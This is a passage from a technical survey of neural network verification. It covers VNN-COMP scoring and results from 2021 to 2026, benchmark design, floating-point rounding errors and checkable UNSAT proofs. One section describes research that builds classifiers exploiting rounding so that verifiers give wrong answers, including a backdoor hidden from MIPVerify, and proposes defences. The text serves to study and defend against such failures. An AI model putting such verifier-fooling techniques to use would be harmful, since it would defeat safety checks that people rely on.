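The organisers run every tool on Amazon's cloud, where each team chooses one of three machines of equal cost. One, which suits CPU-based tools, has 64 virtual processor cores, 256 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. The other two have a GPU but only 8 or 32 cores. Because tools can run on different machines, the competition doesn't measure how well their algorithms would perform on identical hardware.

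A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout, an error or "unknown". If two tools disagree, the one that reports SAT must supply a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore earn points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100:

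benchmark score = 100 × the tool's points / the highest points of any tool

A negative total counts as 0. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size. In 2025, Cersyve, a benchmark on safety certificates for control systems, had 12 problems, and the language benchmark safeNLP had 1,080. One Cersyve problem therefore counted as much as 90 safeNLP problems.

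A wrong answer also lowers the score more on a benchmark with fewer problems. CORA solved 11 of the 12 Cersyve problems and got one wrong. It earned 110 points for the correct answers and lost 150 for the wrong one, so its total was −40 and it scored 0 instead of about 92. A wrong answer on safeNLP lowered its final score by only about 1.4 points.

### Places from 2021 to 2024

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020. α,β-CROWN, nnenum and Marabou all competed in 2021, before NeuralSAT existed. The rules at the time gave extra points for speed. On one ACAS Xu problem in VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds and received 12 points, α,β-CROWN took 64.8 seconds and received 10, and Marabou timed out. Since 2024, every correct answer within the time limit has earned the same number of points.

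Tools with similar scores in a ranking may also have solved different problems. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of König's thesis, examines the 2022 results for fully connected networks. In these results, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, both did well, but each solved many problems that the other did not.

In 2024, tools without a GPU still did well. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) list α,β-CROWN first in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, followed by PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and NNV. All four runners-up used the 64-core CPU machine. The other three tools, including NeuralSAT, had a GPU and finished below them.

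NeuralSAT's eighth place in this list contradicts the second place mentioned earlier. The two placings may come from different ways of scoring. Brix and colleagues provide an alternative ranking in which they penalise missing or incorrect network outputs in the counterexample files. For their main ranking, they ignore these outputs and recompute them from the inputs.

### The two scorings of 2025

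Seven tools finished VNN-COMP 2025. Kaulen and colleagues scored them twice because some counterexamples violated the property on one type of hardware but not on another. This can happen when the output is very close to the limit, because rounding differs slightly between machines. The first scoring required a violation on the organisers' machine. The second, labelled "tolerant" in the table, also accepted outputs that came within 10⁻⁶ of a violation.

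| Tool | Score, strict | Score, tolerant | Solved, strict | Solved, tolerant | Wrong, strict | Wrong, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 2,575 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 2,437 | 2,425 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 2,092 | 2,090 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 1,872 | 1,854 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 1,101 | 1,082 | 0 | 19 |
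| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 1,596 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,439 | 1,057 | 55 | 437 |

The figures cover the 16 benchmarks of the regular track, so the highest possible score was 1600. α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the 2,699 problems in these benchmarks. SobolBox gave by far the most wrong answers because it only samples the network and may report UNSAT without a proof when it finds no violation.

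Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place in the ranking. The scores changed more. Every tool has the same number of counterexamples under both scorings, so no tool gained points for additional ones. The tolerance instead allowed more counterexamples to count as evidence against tools that had reported a proof.

On the image benchmark CIFAR100, for example, the strict scoring credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 200 problems, so on at least 19 of them a proof and a counterexample must both have counted as correct. Under the tolerant scoring, exactly 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and its score on this benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

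That also explains how α,β-CROWN reached 1600 without solving anything new. NNV had the most points on CIFAR100, and when it lost them, α,β-CROWN's score there rose from 67.9 to 100. The remaining point came from MetaRoom, a benchmark about camera movements, where two of PyRAT's proofs no longer counted. NeuralSAT lost 84 points on SoundnessBench, whose properties are all false by design, because 12 of its answers there now counted as wrong. It regained about 14 points on CIFAR100 and MetaRoom.

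For 2026, the organisers wrote new rules for these borderline cases. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the input condition exactly. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is fully valid and can refute another tool's proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns 10 points, but it can't make another tool lose any. Two tools with opposite answers can therefore both score on the same problem. The organisers accept this so that a correct proof isn't marked wrong because of a tiny difference in arithmetic.

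### Small and large networks in 2025

The next table shows selected results under the strict scoring. Each cell gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples. The CORA benchmark comes from the team behind the CORA tool.

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 46 | 137 + 46 | 139 + 47 |
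| safeNLP | 1,080 | 433 + 647 | 425 + 645 | 331 + 647 | 338 + 644 | 340 + 636 |
| CORA | 180 | 22 + 131 | 21 + 131 | 20 + 128 | 19 + 124 | 19 + 4 |
| CIFAR100 | 200 | 100 + 29 | 87 + 25 | 61 + 25 | 0 + 10 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 + 38 | 116 + 37 | 68 + 35 | 0 + 5 | – |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 50 + 50 | 50 + 50 | 9 + 50 | 50 + 50 | 9 + 35 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading tools. Three of them solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and nnenum did so without a GPU. Reluplex had needed more than two hours on average for each proof of property 1.

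The safeNLP networks classify sentences and have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. All five tools found nearly the same number of counterexamples within the 20-second limit, but α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved many more properties than the other three. Both can pass small networks to a mixed-integer solver, which may explain much of the difference.

On the CORA benchmark, the tools differed almost entirely in how many counterexamples they found. The benchmark uses image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons and sets short time limits. nnenum scored 15.0 and α,β-CROWN scored 100, although nnenum proved 19 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 22. nnenum found 4 counterexamples, while the other tools found at least 124. Its low score therefore reflects its search for counterexamples more than its ability to prove properties of wide networks.

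CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet use deep convolutional networks with millions of parameters and a time limit of 100 seconds per problem. Here the tools differed most in the number of proofs. NeuralSAT solved 112 CIFAR100 problems and PyRAT solved 86, but NeuralSAT also gave four wrong answers, which reduced its points from 1,120 to 520. As a result, NeuralSAT scored 27.4 and PyRAT scored 45.3.

α,β-CROWN's team proposed both of these benchmarks, as well as SoundnessBench and NN4Sys, which covers networks used in databases and video streaming. On these four benchmarks, α,β-CROWN scored 367.9 and NeuralSAT 252.2. On the other twelve, they scored 1199.0 and 1178.0. About 85% of α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT thus came from its own team's benchmarks. This isn't proof of an unfair advantage, since the participants voted for them and other teams proposed benchmarks too. For CIFAR100, the team had even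 removed problems that plain CROWN could solve. But developers naturally propose the kinds of network that they have worked on.

nnenum's total also needs context, because it entered only 11 of the 16 benchmarks. It averaged 67 points on those, compared with 53 for NNV, which entered 15 and finished one place higher.

### SAT ReLU

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark by translating Boolean formulas into networks, as the NP-hardness proof in the first section does. He generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Because he knew the correct answer to each one, the benchmark can expose false proofs even if no other tool refutes them.

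A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. As in the hardness proof, each clause can have one ReLU, ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), that detects whether all three literals are false. If the first output is 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs, it reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

The other 2v ReLUs check that each input x is 0 or 1. For a small ε, the second output can add up the terms

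ε − ReLU(ε − x) − ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

which are 0 for truth values and positive for anything in between. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so it has to be a satisfying assignment of the formula.

With this encoding, the triangle relaxation can't refute any formula without a split. If every input is 1/2, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so all the clause ReLUs are 0 and the first output is 1. The second output should be positive, but the relaxation also allows 0, because the upper edges of its two triangles, ε(1 − x) and εx, always add up to ε.

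Splitting on the first of the two ReLUs then works like guessing a variable's value in a SAT solver, because x must be 0 if ReLU(ε − x) is active and 1 if it is inactive. Clause learning should help with this search, since SAT solvers use it on the same formulas.

The 2025 results don't show a benefit from clause learning. NeuralSAT solved all 100 problems, but so did α,β-CROWN and CORA. CORA's developers describe a method that uses zonotopes and splits both inputs and neurons, with no clause learning. NeuralSAT may not have needed its learned clauses either, because these networks have at most 700 ReLUs and its mixed-integer solver may have solved the problems first. Measuring the effect of clause learning would require running NeuralSAT with and without it on larger formulas.

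PyRAT and nnenum each proved only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable cases, so the benchmark was difficult for some tools. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers.

### ReluSplitter and other hard problems

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University developed ReluSplitter because they found many existing problems too easy or too hard to distinguish modern verifiers. Given a network and a property, it turns stable neurons into unstable ones to produce a network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. VeriStable, from the same university, turns unstable neurons into stable ones during its search.

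A simple identity shows how this is possible. A neuron that is always active outputs its input z, and for any number c,

z = ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c.

If c lies between the lower and upper bounds of z, both new ReLUs are unstable. The network's output stays the same, but a verifier now has to handle two unstable neurons where there were none.

If the input region of the running example contains only points where x2 is at least 0, then z3 lies between 0.5 and 2.5, x3 is always active, and the triangle relaxation gives x5 ≤ −0.5. This proves the property x5 ≤ −0.25 without a split. Suppose we then replace x3 with ReLU(z3 − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − z3) + 1.5. At the input (1, 2), z3 is 1.5, so x3 is still 1.5 in the real network, but the relaxation now allows it to be as low as 1. The bound on x5 rises to 0, so the verifier has to split to prove the same property.

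The ReluSplitter benchmark contains original problems from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers, together with harder versions that have more unstable neurons and three times the original time limit. In 2025, it was in the extended track, where α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 problems, PyRAT 77, nnenum 24, CORA 6 and NNV 4. These totals include the original problems, so they don't measure how much the extra unstable neurons slowed each tool. NeuralSAT, whose developers include Nguyen, has no result there. By 2026, the participants had voted ReluSplitter into the regular track.

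Another 2026 benchmark uses image classifiers trained for robustness, which makes a large share of their properties provable. Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000, or about 5%.

| Data set and radius | Timeouts, standard network | Timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
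| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

The wider networks caused about twice as many timeouts at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius but made no difference at the larger one. The networks for the two radii were also trained differently, which may explain the contrast.

### Convergence on GPU bound propagation

Kaulen and colleagues conclude from the 2025 results that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. The competition gives this view some support, since α,β-CROWN has won three times in a row with this design and NeuralSAT computes its bounds in the same way. In 2026, Bright used this approach from the start. The top eight tools that year all ran on a GPU machine, whereas the four runners-up in 2024 all ran on a CPU.

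Lower-ranked tools have converged less. PyRAT came third in 2025 using zonotopes and no GPU. NNV used a GPU machine in 2025 and 2026, but only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees. Even α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT still use a mixed-integer solver for small networks. The two families have therefore partly merged, and neither has fully replaced the other.

Practical reasons may also explain part of the convergence. α,β-CROWN's bound-propagation library is available to other developers, and SuperSimple uses it directly. A general library also makes it easier to enter many benchmarks, which the scoring rewards.

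Marabou did not take part in the final ranking in 2025 or 2026, so neither competition tested a verifier built on Reluplex's simplex approach. In 2024, its last appearance, it came third, running on a CPU. Since then, researchers have added proof-based clause learning and lookahead lemmas to Marabou, and no VNN-COMP ranking includes those versions.

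## Numerical errors, wrong answers and checkable proofs

Proofs that a verifier is complete assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but both verifiers and the networks they check use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 2^54 gives 2^54 again, and subtracting 2^54 then leaves 0. The same sum in the order 2^54 − 2^54 + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms, and a verifier may add them in a different order from the network.

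### Where rounding enters

Simplex repeatedly adds multiples of some equations to others, and each step rounds the coefficients. After many steps, a row of the tableau may no longer follow exactly from the original equations. If such a row puts a variable's largest possible value just below its lower bound, the solver reports a contradiction, even though a solution may exist. Jia and Rinard (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020) mention that Reluplex and the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify had both occasionally given wrong results on large benchmarks.

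Rounding errors can also affect bound propagation. An upper bound must be at least as large as the true maximum, but rounding each intermediate result to the nearest floating-point number can make the bound slightly too low. The verifier may then discard a subproblem that contains a counterexample. Directed rounding prevents this by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. Some bounding methods did this by 2020, but Jia and Rinard found that most ignored rounding error.

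The deployed network also rounds, and the rounding can vary with the implementation. Jia and Rinard compared five ways of computing convolutional layers in PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for Nvidia GPUs. With the same weights and the same image, the outputs usually differed slightly. A verifier that assumes exact real arithmetic doesn't model any of these implementations exactly.

### Networks that exploit rounding errors

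Jia and Rinard tested whether these small differences could make a verifier's answer wrong in practice. They trained one digit classifier and one CIFAR-10 classifier and picked 32 images for each that MIPVerify had proved robust. They then adjusted the brightness of each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, and searched nearby for an image that the deployed network misclassified. They tested five implementations of each network, for a total of 320 cases, and found a counterexample to MIPVerify's claim in 82. A fast GPU method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these.

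CROWN did not make these mistakes on the digit classifier. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the adjusted ones, because its bounds were too loose for such borderline cases. A complete verifier built on CROWN is less protected from such mistakes, since it keeps splitting until its bounds are tight enough to prove properties that hold by a very small margin. CROWN did fail on a small network that Jia and Rinard designed themselves. It claimed that the network was robust, but they found counterexamples in all five implementations.

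In those experiments, the true margin was close to zero. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, produced much larger errors with a network in which two huge terms cancel. If the solver adds the terms in the wrong order, a small number that determines the answer is lost. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 parameter settings they tried, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

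Zombori and colleagues used this construction to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. Brightening one corner pixel made the network change its answer, so it wasn't robust for any test image. MIPVerify found only 4.38% of the images vulnerable, the same figure as for the original network. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing each weight by a tiny amount before verification. A relative change of up to 10⁻⁹ left the accuracy at 98.11%. The defence disables the backdoor about half the time. In a case where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

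Careful rounding prevents errors in a verifier's own solver, but the verifier may still analyze the network as if it ran at full precision. Researchers have built classifiers that behave correctly at full precision but change their predictions in a particular deployment environment. These classifiers could cause every sound verifier the researchers knew of to give wrong answers.

### Planting counterexamples

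A wrong proof can also come from an ordinary programming error. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No other tool had found a counterexample, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. To detect such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of problems in which they planted counterexamples.

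For each false property, Zhou and colleagues chose an input near the edge of the permitted region and a wrong label for it. They trained the network to give the input that label by only a small margin, because a larger one would have made the counterexample easier to find. They combined this with adversarial training, which searches for misclassified inputs and trains the network to classify them correctly. To keep new training examples from undoing earlier progress, they reused the ones from the previous 300 rounds.

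After training, Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger attacks and kept only the properties whose counterexamples these attacks could not find. This left 206 properties across 26 networks with 10 to 75 inputs. In two of the networks, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly classified input. They also included properties without planted counterexamples, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

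The tests covered α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. The table shows the number of false proofs for the three types of network on which any occurred.

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 properties) | Tanh activation (18) | Vision transformer (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, neuron splitting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, input splitting | 7 | 0 | 0 |
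| NeuralSAT, neuron splitting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, input splitting | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| Marabou 2023 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | 0 | not supported |

No verifier gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks or for the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of an image with its average. The library computed bounds as if neighbouring patches never overlapped, so it returned wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from a problem in the way it works with Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

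Comparing the answers of several verifiers can't expose an error that they all share, and this one affected two of the leading tools. Planted counterexamples can expose such an error, but passing the test is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because a tool that always times out would also pass. Many of these problems were hard. On the simplest convolutional networks, for example, PyRAT proved 25% of the properties without planted counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting proved 45%.

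In 2025, this secrecy ended for the VNN-COMP version of SoundnessBench when Kaulen and colleagues stated that all its properties were false. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues added a residual network, in which some connections skip layers.

### Farkas' lemma

It's easy to check a counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT verdict usually comes without evidence, but a verifier can record its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. For constraint-based verifiers, this evidence consists of the same weights from which Marabou learns clauses, and it rests on Farkas' lemma. Marabou uses a version from Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Suppose that a vector V of variables has to satisfy

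A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u.

By the lemma, either some V satisfies all the constraints, or there is a list of weights w, one for each equation, such that w·A·V is negative for every V between l and u, but not both. Such weights prove UNSAT, because any solution would lie within these bounds and satisfy A·V = 0, which would make w·A·V equal to 0.

In the running example, the equations are

- E1: −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − z3 + 1 = 0
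- E2: x1 + x2 − z4 − 1 = 0
- E3: −x3 + x4 − x5 − 1 = 0

The constants fit the lemma if we treat them as multiples of a variable fixed at 1. The negated property adds the bound x5 > −0.25. Suppose the verifier splits on x4 and then, in the active case, on x3. An active x4 adds the equation E4: z4 − x4 = 0, and an active x3 adds E5: z3 − x3 = 0. The search tree has three leaves, each with its own certificate.

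| Leaf | Weighted sum | Result | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x4 inactive | E3 | −x3 + x4 − x5 − 1 | −0.75 |
| x4 active, x3 inactive | −E1 + 0.5·E2 | x1 + z3 − 0.5z4 − 1.5 | −0.5 |
| both active | −E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 − E5 | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − x5 − 3 | −0.25 |

In the second row, for example, x1 is at most 1. Because x3 is inactive and x4 is active, z3 is at most 0 and z4 is at least 0. The sum is therefore at most 1 + 0 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it can't be 0. To check the whole proof, a program only needs to multiply, add and confirm that the three leaves cover every case.

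### Marabou's proof tree

Marabou builds the same kind of tree as it searches. Each split creates two branches, and each leaf stores the weights that prove its contradiction. The solver needs no extra search to find these weights. Every row of its tableau is a weighted sum of the original equations, so it only has to track the weights as it changes the rows.

Marabou also tightens the bounds on its variables thousands of times during a search. It keeps two lists of weights per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound changes, because storing a separate proof each time would take too much memory. Some bounds follow from the shape of the ReLU rather than from an equation, so Marabou stores them as lemmas, each with the rule that justifies it.

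The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query. It then checks that each split covers both states of a ReLU, that each lemma follows from a permitted rule, and that the weights at each leaf give a negative sum. It never divides, which makes it less sensitive to rounding than the solver. The tree can still be exponentially large. Guaranteeing short proofs for all true properties would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory.

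Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them, with proofs containing more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per proof. The checker rejected the weights at only 77 leaves, spread over 16 proofs. They passed these leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed that each was UNSAT within 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore correct despite the rejected weights.

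Producing proofs increased Marabou's running time by an average of 5.7%, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original query. But Isac and colleagues had switched off the bound-tightening methods that Marabou's proofs couldn't yet cover, and the 5.7% doesn't include the time lost by doing without them. The proofs also begin only after Marabou preprocesses the query, so they don't cover errors in that step.

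In later work, the best method from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. *PICID* (2025), which also learns clauses from proofs, has Marabou test each list of weights before storing it and mark the failures for a numerically stable external solver. It can write its proofs in Alethe, a format for SMT solvers.

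The original checker is part of Marabou and written in C++, so it may contain errors of its own. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that a verifier is usually too complex to prove correct, but a proof checker is small enough. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that its method of checking certificates is correct.

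### Proofs from abstraction-based verifiers

CROWN's bounds can also serve as certificates. In the running example, when x4 is active, CROWN derives x5 ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3, which corresponds to the third weighted sum in the table. It derives this bound from x3 ≥ z3, which holds whether or not x3 is active, so the proof needs two leaves instead of three. In general, the slopes α and multipliers β that β-CROWN chooses determine a weighted sum of the constraints. A checker could use these values to recalculate the bound with directed rounding.

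These proofs can also be large. The relaxations depend on the bounds of the hidden neurons, and those bounds need proofs too. β-CROWN averaged more than 200,000 branches per property on one small CIFAR-10 network, so storing the slopes and multipliers for every leaf would take a lot of memory. A verifier could store only its splits and let the checker find suitable slopes and multipliers itself, but the checker would then be slower and more complicated.

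In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong and colleagues argue that verifiers need to provide evidence for their UNSAT verdicts. Verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, so bugs are inevitable, and researchers have reported several false proofs. Duong and colleagues also write that UNSAT verdicts currently come with no evidence, which is true of most verifiers but not of Marabou in its proof mode.

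In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) instead produce proofs about a smaller network. CORA merges neurons with similar bounds by removing them and adding an interval to the next layer that covers all their possible contributions. The complete proof combines a proof that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original with a Marabou proof that the smaller network satisfies the property.

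In the running example, removing x3, which lies between 0 and 2.5, leaves x5 = x4 − 1 − r, where r can be any number in that range. Since x4 is at most 2, this proves x5 ≤ 1 but not x5 ≤ −0.25. The method would then have to restore x3, so it gains nothing on such a small network. On a large one, it might need only a fraction of the neurons. The procedure first uses any fast verifier to find a small network that is precise enough, and produces a proof only after that verifier returns UNSAT.

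Elboher and colleagues expect these proofs to be smaller than proofs about the full network, but they describe the method as work in progress and leave its evaluation to future work. The method does not produce proofs for the linear bounds and splits of α,β-CROWN.

Constraint-based verifiers therefore still have an advantage in checkable evidence, mainly because Marabou has had a working proof system since 2022. Producing proofs makes Marabou much slower, however, because proof mode supports only some of its features. In the experiment with neural activation patterns described earlier, the version that learned clauses from proofs took about 43 times as long as the fully optimised Marabou. The advantage need not last, since both families can justify their bounds with weighted sums of linear constraints.

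### From the proof to the deployed network

A checked proof applies to a network only if the constraints it starts from describe that network correctly. If a program misreads a pooling layer and passes the wrong equations to both the verifier and the checker, the proof may be valid but apply to a different network. A separately written checker that reads the original network file would reduce this risk.

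The counterexamples that Jia and Rinard found arise from rounding in the deployed network, so even a perfect proof about the network in real arithmetic doesn't rule them out. Verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary doesn't guarantee safety either, because, as they point out, the effect of rounding has no fixed limit, especially if an attacker designed the network. Exact solvers wouldn't be enough, because common deep-learning libraries don't run networks in exact arithmetic. A verifier can account for rounding in the deployed network, but its result then holds only for certain implementations, which they think should be specified.

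Jia and Rinard also suggest changing the network so that rounding no longer matters. Suppose that every neuron's output is a multiple of s0 and every weight is a multiple of s1. Each exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s0·s1. If the rounding error is always less than half of s0·s1, the network can round each sum to the nearest multiple and recover the exact value. The verifier and every implementation would then agree. Binarised networks are an extreme form of this idea, and sound and complete verifiers for them already exist. However, Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied training and verification much less for these networks than for ordinary ones.
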